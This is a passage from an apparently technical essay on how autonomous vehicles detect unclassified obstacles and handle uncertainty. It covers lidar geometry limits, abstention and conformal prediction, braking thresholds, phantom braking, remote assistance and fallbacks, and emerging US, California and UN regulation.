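Clustering works directly on the lidar's points. A rotating lidar has a vertical stack of lasers, so it records a column of points in every direction. Bansal and colleagues use an algorithm called Depth Clustering, which goes up each column and calculates the slope between consecutive points. The slope is near 0° on a flat road and near 90° on an upright surface. Where the slope changes by more than 10°, the algorithm assigns the point to an obstacle, and it then groups neighbouring obstacle points. It needs no training data, and it processes 169,600 points in 40 milliseconds on a single processor core.

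Because the method uses only geometry, Bansal and colleagues could prove which obstacles it always detects. On level ground, if every beam that hits something returns, it detects any upright object hit by two neighbouring beams in a column. *Verifiable Obstacle Detection* (2022) tested the algorithm on 98,224 obstacles that people had labelled as vehicles, pedestrians, cyclists or unknown in Waymo's public recordings. The proof is probably better evidence than this test that the algorithm would detect a mattress, because the proof doesn't depend on an object's category. *Synergistic Perception and Control Simplex for Verifiable Safe Vertical Landing* (2023) adapts the guarantee to air taxis.

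### Why learned occupancy can still carry a category list

Newer systems train a neural network to fill in a three-dimensional grid of small cubes, called voxels, often from camera images alone. Unlike a simple grid, the network can estimate the hidden back of a van or the shape of a distant kerb, but it has to learn this from examples.

| Method | Where its knowledge comes from | Category list |
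|---|---|---|
| Occupancy grid and free space | Measurements of how reliable the sensor is | None |
| Depth Clustering | Geometry and thresholds that engineers set | None |
| Velocity per cell | Shifts between grids, or recorded tracks of road users | None, or only the road users in the recordings |
| Learned occupancy | Measured depth, usually with category labels | Usually the labels' list |

*ODG* (Shi, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) trains a network of the last kind using both depth and category labels. The depth signal is the same for a mattress as for a wall, since both stop a laser beam. But the category labels restrict the network to a fixed list again. In the usual set-up, which *ProOOD* (Zhang, Duan and colleagues, 2026) follows, the network gives each voxel a number from 0 to $K$, where 0 means empty and every other number stands for a known category. No number stands for "filled by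 something else", so the network has to label the mattress's voxels as empty or as the wrong category.

Misclassifying an object would matter little if the planner used only whether each voxel was occupied. Zhang, Duan and colleagues show an earlier model labelling a piece of clothing as a bicyclist, and a car with such a planner would still avoid it. The dangerous error is marking an object's voxels as empty. A camera-based network may make this error more often with unfamiliar objects because it infers depth from familiar shapes.

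The published results mostly measure whether a network can identify filled voxels that belong to no known category, rather than whether a vehicle can avoid an object without classifying it. The first system built for this task, from *Out-of-Distribution Semantic Occupancy Prediction* (Zhang, Duan and colleagues, 2025), had an AUROC of 65.5%, compared with 50% for random guessing. Its AUPRC was 31.8% within a radius of 1.2 metres.

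ProOOD, from the same group, keeps a running average of the network's features for each known category and checks how well each voxel matches these averages. On the VAA-KITTI test set, it raised AUPRC by 19.3 points over its baseline. It also improved the labelling of rare known categories, which make up less than 2% of the training data. Unknown objects tend to be mislabelled as these categories. However, ProOOD fills in hidden parts of the scene by blending the averages of known categories, which could make the unseen side of a mattress look more familiar than the visible side and so harder to detect as unknown.

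Another approach is to train a detector to draw three-dimensional boxes around objects of any kind, a version of the objectness scoring in the previous section. *Towards 3D Objectness Learning in an Open World* (2025) takes this approach and identifies the limited quantity and variety of three-dimensional training data as the main obstacle.

### What the beams miss

Geometric methods depend on a beam hitting the object and coming back. Bansal and colleagues give the width an object needs if a lidar with horizontal step $\Psi$, in degrees, is to hit it at distance $D$:

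$$w \geq \frac{\Psi D \pi}{180}$$

The main lidar in Waymo's public dataset has a step of 0.136°. It sits 2.18 metres above the road, with 64 lasers covering 20° vertically. The heights below estimate how tall an object on the road must be to guarantee that two neighbouring beams hit it, assuming the lasers are evenly spaced.

| Distance | Width needed | Height needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 2.4 cm | 12 cm |
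| 20 m | 4.7 cm | 22 cm |
| 42 m | 10 cm | 47 cm |
| 75 m | 18 cm | 83 cm |

Detection of a tyre fragment 20 cm high would therefore not be guaranteed at 42 metres, the distance Uber's car needed to stop from 45 mph. Limits like these can be used to calculate the maximum speed from which a car can stop in time. If detection of anything 22 cm high is guaranteed at 20 metres, a car with a half-second delay and braking at 7 m/s² can travel at about 30 mph. Nobody can calculate a comparable speed for a neural detector, because its misses do not follow a known rule.

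**Thin chains.** A chain one centimetre thick is thinner than the gap between this lidar's beams even when the car is close, so no column gets two hits. A grid can also mark the chain's cell as probably empty after a beam has hit the chain. Suppose one beam hits it and four pass above or below it through the same cell. If a hit adds 0.85 to the cell's log-odds of being occupied and a miss subtracts 0.85, the probability falls from 50% to about 7%. Engineers can give hits more weight than misses, but stray returns from rain or dust then make empty cells look occupied. The robotaxis that drove into chains may have had this problem, although it is not in the recall reports.

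**Low objects beside the car.** The same lidar's lowest beam reaches the ground 6.7 metres away. Two metres from the sensor, that beam is about 1.5 metres above the road, so the car needs lower sensors to detect a person lying there. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025), the robotaxi company Zoox found that a stopped or barely moving car could lose track of a person lying right next to it and set off. Keeping the person's cells filled until a beam showed they were empty would directly address this problem, if the grid had registered the person in the first place.

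**Dark surfaces, haze and fog.** The proof does not cover surfaces that absorb the beam or let it through. The light returned from a large matt surface falls roughly with the square of the distance, so a surface that reflects a sixteenth as much light can be detected only to about a quarter of the range. Bansal and colleagues also give a rule of thumb that haze cuts a lidar's range to a tenth and dense fog cuts it to a hundredth, which would reduce 75 metres to 75 centimetres. The rule leaves out the weakening that occurs even in clear air, so it probably exaggerates the loss.

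**Overhanging loads.** A plank sticking out of the back of a lorry can be several metres long, but only its end may be visible from the car behind. If the end is 5 cm wide, the lidar is certain to hit it only within about 21 metres. The plank doesn't touch the road, so software that looks for free road surface may treat the road under it as free. Bansal and colleagues handle height by checking only whether an object is high enough for the car to pass underneath. If that check were wrong about the plank, the system would treat it like an overhead sign that the car can drive under.

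### Class-free layers beside the main system

Bansal and colleagues propose using geometry only as a backup. Ordinary software with neural networks drives the car, and a separate safety layer runs Depth Clustering on the same lidar data. The safety layer intervenes if it finds an obstacle in the car's way that the main detector has missed. They tested this in simulation by deliberately making the main detector fail. Such a backup is plausibly needed, since in three of the four fatal crashes for which they found public investigation reports, the car had not detected a lorry, a semi-trailer or a crash barrier in its path. These objects are far larger than the limits in the table.

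Zoox has published the most about such a layer on public roads. Its safety case (Zoox, 2026) describes an extra collision check with "its own perception and algorithms" that decides whether the main system's planned path is safe and can intervene. Zoox's job advertisement *Software Engineer* (2026) adds that this Collision Avoidance System looks for obstacles along the intended path by processing raw sensor data with geometric algorithms and deep learning. Zoox also holds a patent, listed by Justia, on using an object's contour to avoid collisions, but the patent does not show whether the cars use this method.

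Zoox does not disclose which sensors feed the layer, how certain the layer must be before it brakes, how often it intervenes, or how often it is wrong. The company also does not say whether the deep-learning part uses categories, so "class-free" may describe only half of the layer. The Next Web (2026) points out that the safety case gives no figure for the fleet's current safety level. Axios' *How Zoox decided its robotaxi was safe* (2026) notes that the safety case rests on the company's own method and not on independent certification.

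A safety layer can also act after perception, by checking the vehicle's planned movements. NVIDIA's *An Introduction to the Safety Force Field* describes a check of this kind that separates obstacle avoidance from the rules of the road, and NVIDIA says it has proved the check's guarantees mathematically. Because the check relies on the perception system to detect obstacles, it would not have helped with a lorry that the car never detected, though a layer with its own perception might have.

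Independent perception also produces false alarms. Bansal and colleagues write that perceiving an obstacle as closer than it is reduces performance but does not harm direct collision avoidance. That holds for the obstacle in front, but braking unnecessarily can cause a collision from behind. In April 2024, according to NHTSA, a Zoox test car wrongly predicted a collision with a motorcycle that was weaving through traffic and braked hard, and the motorcycle ran into the back of it. NHTSA does not say which part of the software made the mistake.

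### A bag, a tyre, steam and a child

Geometry gives an object's size, position and speed, but not whether the car can safely drive through it or whether it is about to move. Those two facts often determine what the car should do.

| On or beside the road | What geometry shows | What decides the action | Sensible action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plastic bag blowing across the lane | Half a metre wide, moving into the car's path | It is not solid | Carry on |
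| Piece of lorry tyre | 15 cm high, stationary | It is solid, and may be too high for the car to clear | Change lane or slow, without braking hard in front of traffic |
| Steam from a manhole | A large shape with changing edges | The car cannot see what is behind it | Slow down until the car can stop within the distance it can see |
| Child crouching at the kerb | 60 cm high, stationary, outside the lane | It may be a person, who may move | Slow down and leave more room |

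Geometry alone is most nearly enough for the tyre, because height and position largely determine whether the car can pass over it. With the bag, relying on geometry would make the car avoid something harmless, because the bag is moving into its path just as a dog would be.

Droplets in steam can reflect a lidar beam early, which makes the steam look like a wall, or scatter the beam, which hides whatever is behind. Smoke has similar effects. On 20 June 2026, an empty Zoox car drove into a fire scene hidden by heavy smoke, then braked hard while trying to steer away. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) says the software might not detect and respond to heavy smoke. The recall covered 105 cars. The report doesn't mention the collision layer, so it is unclear whether that layer caused the braking.

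A crouching child is the hardest case, because measuring speed can't distinguish the child from a rubbish bag of the same size. If the child is 1.5 metres from the car's path and runs at 3 m/s, the car has half a second before the child reaches its path. At 30 mph, the car travels 6.7 metres in that time and needs about 13 metres to stop, even if it brakes immediately. At 15 mph, it needs about 3 metres. The car therefore has to slow down before the child moves, and the only reason to do so is that the shape might be a child.

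### Would a few coarse properties be enough?

Defenders of class-free avoidance can reply that, in these cases, a vehicle needs to know only whether an object is solid, can move, might be a person or blocks the view. These are the four yes-or-no questions from the earlier discussion of category schemes. Elfes already suggested that grid cells could store properties such as "danger" alongside occupancy. If the four answers are correct, the vehicle can combine them with the object's size and position to choose the right action in every row of the table.

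A car can detect some of an object's properties without classifying it, but others are harder to determine. Steam lets part of a laser beam through, so a lidar that records several returns per beam can often tell it from a wall. A bag changes shape and drifts with the wind, which a car may detect if it can track the bag for a second or two. Thin plastic and rubber both reflect radar weakly, so a car relying on radar could mistake a tyre fragment for a bag. Range measurements can't distinguish a crouching child from a full rubbish bag. That takes a camera and a network trained on pictures of people, which is still a classifier, but with two categories instead of twenty. It can misclassify a child in an unusual pose or costume with high confidence.

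The car could instead assume the worst whenever it is unsure. Suppose it slows from 30 to 15 mph for 30 metres at every knee-high object that it cannot rule out as a person. Ignoring braking and acceleration time, each slowdown adds about 2.2 seconds. Twenty such objects in a mile would add 45 seconds to a two-minute drive, but two would add less than 5. The cautious default is therefore practical only if the car can confidently classify most of what it passes, for example as a bin, a hydrant or a bollard. The category list then no longer has to be complete, because the car drives normally past familiar things and treats everything else with caution.

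The main danger is then that the system wrongly judges an object safe to drive into. Waymo's software made this kind of error when it gave a utility pole a low damage score. A safety layer that ignored such scores and braked for anything large and upright would have caught the error, but it would also brake for harmless things such as steam.

Little public evidence shows how accurately a car can judge these properties. Yan and colleagues gave foam blocks, rubbish bags, ladders and metal barriers the same "outlier" label in DriveOSS, so a system can score well on it without being able to tell which of these objects it could safely hit.

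## When should a system abstain, and what should the vehicle do then?

If a car's classifier can't reliably distinguish a child at the kerb from a rubbish bag, it can withhold the label, which is called abstention. The car still has to act, because at 30 mph it covers 13 metres every second, and keeping the same speed is as much a decision as braking. Since a wrong label and a collision have very different consequences, a rule that works well for withholding labels can be unsafe for driving.

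### When a classifier should withhold a label

The standard answer is Chow's rule, from 1970. Suppose a wrong label costs 1 and abstaining costs $c$, some fraction of that. If the top category has probability $p$, the expected cost of giving that label is $1-p$, the chance that it is wrong. The classifier should answer when this is no more than the cost of abstaining:

$$1-p \le c \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p \ge 1-c$$

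*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example with $c = 0.2$, which makes one error as bad as five abstentions. The classifier should then answer only if it is at least 80% sure. It doesn't need the exact probability, since 88% and 96% lead to the same decision.

*Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) uses a version of the rule in which the penalty for abstaining can vary from one input to the next, which suits a car. Abstaining on an object 100 metres away does little harm because later frames will show it better, while at 15 metres the planner needs whatever information it can get. But both versions of the rule treat all errors as equally serious, although mistaking a pedestrian for a traffic cone is far worse than the reverse.

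Developers who can't assign a numerical penalty to abstention can set a target instead, as in two of the models in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021). One limits the error rate among the inputs the classifier answers and has it answer as many as possible within that limit. The other fixes the share of inputs the classifier must answer and minimizes the errors among them.

A risk–coverage curve shows what either target would cost. Coverage is the share of inputs that the classifier answers, and risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. Suppose a classifier labels ten objects, ranked from most to least confident, and gets the sixth, ninth and tenth wrong:

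| Objects answered | Coverage | Wrong answers | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 5 most confident | 50% | 0 | 0% |
| The 8 most confident | 80% | 1 | 12.5% |
| All 10 | 100% | 3 | 30% |

Conformal prediction reports a set of labels, so the system does not have to choose between giving one label and giving none. Suppose developers have nine labelled pictures that they did not use in training. For each picture, they record the softmax share that the classifier gave to the correct label, and the lowest of the nine shares is 30%. On the road, the system reports every category with a share of at least 30%.

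If a new object comes from the same source as the nine pictures, each of the ten is equally likely to have the lowest share for its correct label. The new object's share therefore has at most a one-in-ten chance of being lower than all the others, so the reported set contains the correct label at least 90% of the time. This holds even for a poor classifier, though its sets will be long and unhelpful. In general, with $n$ pictures and a permitted error rate $\alpha$, the cut-off is the $k$-th highest recorded share, where $k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$.

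In the earlier example, a 70% threshold rejected the person pushing a bicycle, whose shares were 55% for "pedestrian" and 45% for "bicycle". Conformal prediction would report "pedestrian or bicycle", and a planner could prepare for both.

### Why the guarantees fail for unlisted objects

The portable toilet in the same example had a 98% share for "car". Chow's rule would accept that label unless the penalty for abstaining were less than about 2% of the penalty for an error. The rule requires the true probability of each label, and softmax shares are at best probabilities among the listed categories. If $u$ is the chance that the object belongs to none of those categories, and $p$ is the probability of "car" among them, the probability that the object is a car is $(1-u)\,p$. For the toilet, $u$ is 1, so the true probability is zero. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and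 Unknown* (2018) notes that exact probabilities are unavailable in practice even for known categories. For those categories, though, a developer can at least check the estimates against labelled examples.

Risk–coverage curves mislead for a similar reason. In the ten-object test, the classifier made no errors on its five most confident answers. If the vehicle also encounters two portable toilets that the classifier mistakes for cars with similarly high confidence, two of the seven answers above the same threshold are wrong. The risk at that threshold is then 29%, up from 0% in the test.

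Conformal prediction would report the set "car" for the toilet. No set of listed categories can contain the right label for an unlisted object, so the sets are right 0% of the time for such objects instead of the guaranteed 90%. If unlisted objects make up 0.3% of encounters, as in the earlier fleet example, the sets still contain the right label in at least 99.7% × 90%, or 89.7%, of all encounters. A company that monitored only this overall average would not notice the failure.

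The guarantee can also weaken for listed objects when a fleet moves to a new city, for the same reason the Good–Turing estimate does. If an "other" category is added and the nine pictures include odd objects, the guarantee extends only to odd objects from the same source as those pictured.

### When to brake for something without a name

A car doesn't need a label to decide whether to brake. Let $p$ be the probability that something solid is in its path, $B$ the cost of braking needlessly and $C$ the cost of a collision. Assume for now that braking always prevents the collision. Braking then has an expected cost of $(1-p)B$, and carrying on has an expected cost of $pC$. The car should brake when

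$$pC > (1-p)B \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p > \frac{B}{B+C}$$

If a collision is a thousand times as bad as braking needlessly, the threshold for braking is 1/1,001, or about 0.1%. A classifier that assigns a 79% probability to "pedestrian" should withhold the label under the 80% rule, but the car should have started braking long before the probability got that high. The detector in the opening section dropped a cyclist with a score of 0.3 because its threshold was 0.5. That threshold was meant for labelling, but it was in effect used to decide whether to brake.

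The losses depend on the traffic. Suppose another vehicle is close behind, and hard braking has a 1% chance of causing a rear-end crash as bad as the one it would prevent. With $C$ at 1,000, that risk adds 10 to the expected loss from braking, raising it from 1 to 11. The threshold becomes 11/1,011, or about 1.1%, which is about eleven times as high as on an empty road.

A low threshold makes a car brake needlessly often. Suppose a car makes ten uncertain judgements a mile and 0.1% of them wrongly trigger the brakes. (This false-alarm rate matches the braking threshold only by coincidence.) The car then brakes needlessly once every 100 miles, or 120 times a year for someone who drives 12,000 miles a year. Reducing that to about once a year would require a false-alarm rate of roughly 0.001%.

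### Phantom braking and rear-end crashes

Drivers call needless automatic braking "phantom braking." In February 2022, NHTSA opened an investigation into about 416,000 Tesla cars after receiving 354 complaints in nine months. Owners reported sudden braking at highway speeds, sometimes several times on one trip. NHTSA also investigated unexpected emergency braking in Hondas, and in 2024 it widened that investigation to nearly 3 million vehicles. Complaints don't show how often phantom braking happens, because most owners never file one and nobody records how far the cars have driven.

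Robotaxis give clearer evidence of harm from hard braking. NHTSA opened an investigation into Cruise in December 2022 after three crashes in which its cars braked hard and other vehicles rear-ended them. Cruise recalled nearly 1,200 cars in 2024 to correct the problem. Two motorcycles hit braking Zoox test cars in similar crashes in spring 2024, one of them in April. Zoox recalled 258 vehicles in 2025 over unexpected hard braking.

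Developers can make their systems slower to brake to avoid such crashes, as Uber did with its one-second action suppression. Regulators have only begun to test for needless braking. NHTSA's 2024 rule on automatic emergency braking includes two false-alarm tests. The car drives over a steel plate in one and between two parked cars in the other, but a system could pass both and still brake needlessly every 100 miles.

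### What each fallback needs

Hard braking is only one response to uncertainty. The times in this table are partly estimates, based on gentle braking of 2 to 3 m/s².

| Fallback | Time needed | Information needed | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow early | About 3 seconds from 30 to 15 mph | That something ahead is uncertain | Holds up traffic behind |
| Keep more distance | About 10 seconds to add 20 metres | Position and speed of the vehicle ahead | Another car fills the gap |
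| Stop in lane | 4 to 5 seconds and 30 metres from 30 mph | That stopping here is safe | Rear-end crash, or a blocked ambulance |
| Pull over | Ten seconds to several minutes | A free place to stop and a clear path to it | The car moves when it should stay still |
| Ask a remote human | Under a second for the connection, then seconds or minutes | A working connection and usable pictures | A wrong answer, or a queue |
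| Hand control to a driver | About 2 to 26 seconds in one experiment | That the driver is awake and ready | The driver takes over without understanding the scene |

A car at 30 mph reaches an object 40 metres ahead in three seconds. Only slowing or stopping is reliably quick enough, and the other fallbacks are mostly useful after the car has dealt with the immediate danger.

Pulling over requires the most information about the surroundings. When a car abandons a trip, engineers call the state it reaches a minimal risk condition. Koopman points out that the risk need not be minimal. The SAE definition describes only a stable, stopped state intended to reduce the risk of a crash. Cruise's car was maneuvering to reach such a state when it dragged the pedestrian, so a fallback can cause more harm than staying put.

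Handing control to a driver is the slowest way to deal with a sudden hazard. *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017) reports that drivers in a simulator took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control when nothing was urgent. An earlier UN regulation for automated lane keeping normally gives the driver at least ten seconds to respond before the car begins to stop by itself. At 70 mph, a car travels about 310 metres in ten seconds, much farther than it could detect most debris.

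A driver who is already supposed to be watching is not a dependable fallback. The NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations* describes people as poor monitors of automation, citing decades of research in several industries. A robotaxi without a steering wheel or a driver can't use this fallback.

### How much a remote human can do

Remote assistance lets a car request guidance from a person elsewhere. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, summarises how seven US companies described their systems. Remote staff generally can't steer or brake and can only give advice or approve a proposed manoeuvre, but Tesla's staff can drive a car remotely at up to 10 mph.

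The average one-way delay ranged from 100 milliseconds to at least 300. Waymo's was 150 milliseconds for its US staff and 250 for those in the Philippines, so a round trip took 0.3 to 0.5 seconds. A car at 30 mph travels 4 to 7 metres in that time. May Mobility reported a worst-case one-way delay of 500 milliseconds. Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but it found no research or federal standard on what delay is safe for remote advice. When staff give advice, the connection probably adds less delay than the time a person needs to look at the pictures and understand the scene.

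All seven companies refused to disclose how often their cars ask for help, but Waymo's staffing puts a rough upper limit on how much help its cars can get. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 agents are on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, which drive more than four million miles a week. That staffing provides about 42 million seconds of attention a week. If the cars made ten uncertain judgements a mile, the fleet would make at least 40 million a week, leaving about one second for each. Remote staff can therefore help with only a small share of uncertain cases, and the car has to handle the rest alone.

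The companies also told Markey that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. But in January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin passed a school bus after a remote worker wrongly told it that the bus had no active signals. A simple explanation is that a car requests help when its own evidence is inconclusive, so it has little basis for rejecting the answer. Markey's office asks whether a slow connection or the lack of a US driving licence was to blame, but neither fits well, because the car had already stopped when it requested help and the worker was in Michigan.

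A fleet can also send remote workers too many requests at once. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco put out traffic lights across much of the city. Waymo's cars are designed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a remote worker a request for confirmation. Waymo said that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that the surge of requests caused a backlog, and some cars waited long enough to add to the congestion. Each request may have been sensible on its own, but the fallback failed because the power cut triggered so many at the same time.

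Aurora (2026), which operates driverless lorries, told Markey that if nobody answered a lorry's request for help, the lorry would carry out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. This assumes that the lorry can find a safe place without that help. Getting a stopped vehicle moving again can be a separate problem. At Waymo, only the US-based Event Response Team could move a stopped vehicle, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026).

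### When stopping is the hazard

A stopped car can block an ambulance, even if stopping seems safe in a crash calculation. NHTSA (2026) wrote to developers of driverless cars on 8 July about "a clear pattern" of interference with police and other emergency crews. It had documented cars blocking ambulances and firefighters, driving into active emergency scenes, and failing to respond to flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones. NHTSA rejected the idea that emergency scenes are rare edge cases and called the inability to handle them a functional insufficiency, meaning the system can be inadequate even when nothing is broken.

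The letter describes two opposite errors. Driving past flares into a fire scene is not cautious enough, while stopping in front of a fire engine is a kind of caution that suits an empty street. Lowering the braking threshold would reduce the first error but could increase the second. To avoid both, the car has to recognise that it is in an emergency scene and find a way out, which takes more information than braking does.

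Driving around an obstacle can also be wrong. In November 2026, a Waymo car in San Francisco tried to pass police cars that were running a traffic break, in which officers deliberately hold back the vehicles behind them (Woodard, 2026, *Waymo Encounters Police Blockade And Speeds Right By*). A car could detect every police car accurately and still do this, because cars normally overtake slow vehicles.

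### What the rules require

No US federal safety standard prescribes what a driverless car must do when it can't continue normally. In its July letter, NHTSA demanded that companies present solutions by the end of the month but specified no penalties, as The Next Web noted in *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference*. The agency did say it would use its existing enforcement powers against developers that left significant safety problems unaddressed, and it has announced work on safety standards for automated vehicles.

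California has gone further with rules that its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) approved on 28 April 2026. The emergency-response provisions took effect on 1 July. According to ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations*, companies must answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds, and local officials can keep robotaxis out of an area during an emergency. Under a January draft of the rules, an official would send a message marking out the area, and the company would have to direct its fleet to leave or avoid it.

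The DMV also expanded its reporting requirements to cover both hard braking and immobilised vehicles, Transport Topics reported in *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks*. Collecting both is useful because a company can often reduce one by increasing the other. The DMV can limit a fleet's size, speed, locations or weather conditions when public safety requires it. Companies must also show that their system poses no "unreasonable risk", a term the rules don't define, as the law blog Inside Global Tech points out.

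In October, California added fines for companies whose robotaxis block first responders for more than 30 minutes, according to Engadget's *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders* (2026). Half an hour is a long time at a fire, and because the fines apply only after that, they will penalise failures to remove a stranded car more than the decision to stop. Texas is also introducing licences and requiring emergency-response plans after robotaxis blocked crews there, EMS1 reported in *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026).

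A UN vehicle-standards forum approved Regulation No. 185, on automated driving systems, in June 2026, and the United Nations (2026) notified member countries on 30 July. The regulation will take effect six months later, at the end of January 2027, unless more than a fifth of the countries in the underlying agreement object. The United States belongs to a different agreement, under which the forum adopted a matching global technical regulation. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that the agency would have to start a domestic process to incorporate the matching regulation and could decide not to.

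The UN text distinguishes between systems that rely on a person to take over and systems that do not. If that person fails to respond, the car must bring itself to a "mitigated risk condition", according to *The UN GTR for ADS* (2026), a summary by the vehicle-security company AUTOCRYPT. The drafters replaced "minimal risk manoeuvre" in one table with a reference to this condition, a more modest and accurate name.

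According to UNECE's *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), the regulation relies mainly on safety cases, company procedures and monitoring after deployment, with few pass-or-fail tests. Developers can therefore choose a fallback that suits the situation, but weak fallbacks are harder to identify. In April, SAE noted in a proposal on reporting failed fallbacks (2026) that the draft required no report when a car reached the mitigated risk condition but stopped in an unsafe place. Stopping across a fire station's exit might therefore count as a successful fallback. The first version also does not address remote assistance, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), which tracks the drafting papers.

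The drafters also had to decide what their own categories covered. An advocacy group, Sentient Futures, proposed counting animals as "other road users". The draft already described animal behaviour in as much detail as that of pedestrians and cyclists. But some experts asked whether the proposal would require a car to respond to insects. They postponed the question to a later meeting.

### Slowing before the label is settled

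Graded caution means a car slows a little as its uncertainty grows, without waiting for a label or for a probability high enough to justify hard braking. Small reductions in speed can make a large difference. Suppose a child runs out 15 metres ahead of a car that takes half a second to react and then brakes at 7 m/s². If the car was travelling at 30 mph, it hits the child at about 18 mph, but if it was travelling at 25 mph, it stops just in time.

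The braking calculation also supports a graded response. Let a collision cost 1,000 and a needless hard braking 1, as before. Suppose that slowing from 30 to 25 mph costs 0.05 when it proves needless, and that it prevents half of the collisions that hard braking would prevent. These figures are invented, but they give three ranges:

| Probability of a solid obstacle | Cheapest response |
|---|---|
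| Below 0.01% | Carry on |
| 0.01% to 0.19% | Slow to 25 mph |
| Above 0.19% | Brake hard |

With only two options, the car would brake hard once the probability reached 0.1%. If it can also slow down, hard braking is worthwhile only at almost twice that probability, because slowing already removes half of the danger. Adding a milder response can therefore reduce phantom braking as well as collisions.

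Graded caution does delay traffic. Driving 30 metres at 25 mph instead of 30 takes about 0.45 seconds longer, ignoring the time spent changing speed. Ten such slowdowns in a mile add 4.5 seconds to a two-minute drive, or nearly 4%. Each adds about a fifth as much delay as a slowdown to 15 mph in the earlier example. In dense traffic, the total delay is larger because every car behind has to slow too, and some drivers will brake harder than the car in front did. The case for graded caution is therefore strongest on city streets, where speeds are low and people may step out. On a freeway, a car that keeps slowing for shadows can become a hazard.

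The UN regulation prohibits unreasonable disruption to traffic, but draft UK guidance states that other road users may still have to adjust their speed in normal interactions, such as when a car waits to turn. Occasional gentle slowing seems consistent with this, though the guidance does not mention uncertainty about objects. California's new reports won't settle how much slowing is acceptable either, because they cover hard braking and immobilised cars but not gentle slowing.

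Graded caution works only if the car has some sign that it should be uncertain. If the classifier were the only source of doubt, the car would not slow at all for the portable toilet to which the classifier gave a 98% share for "car". A better trigger would combine several signs, such as a label that keeps changing, an occupied patch of road where no object has been detected, or a "parked car" much smaller than any real one. In Tempe, the system's label for Herzberg kept changing, and this began early enough that mild braking in response would have made the impact much slower.
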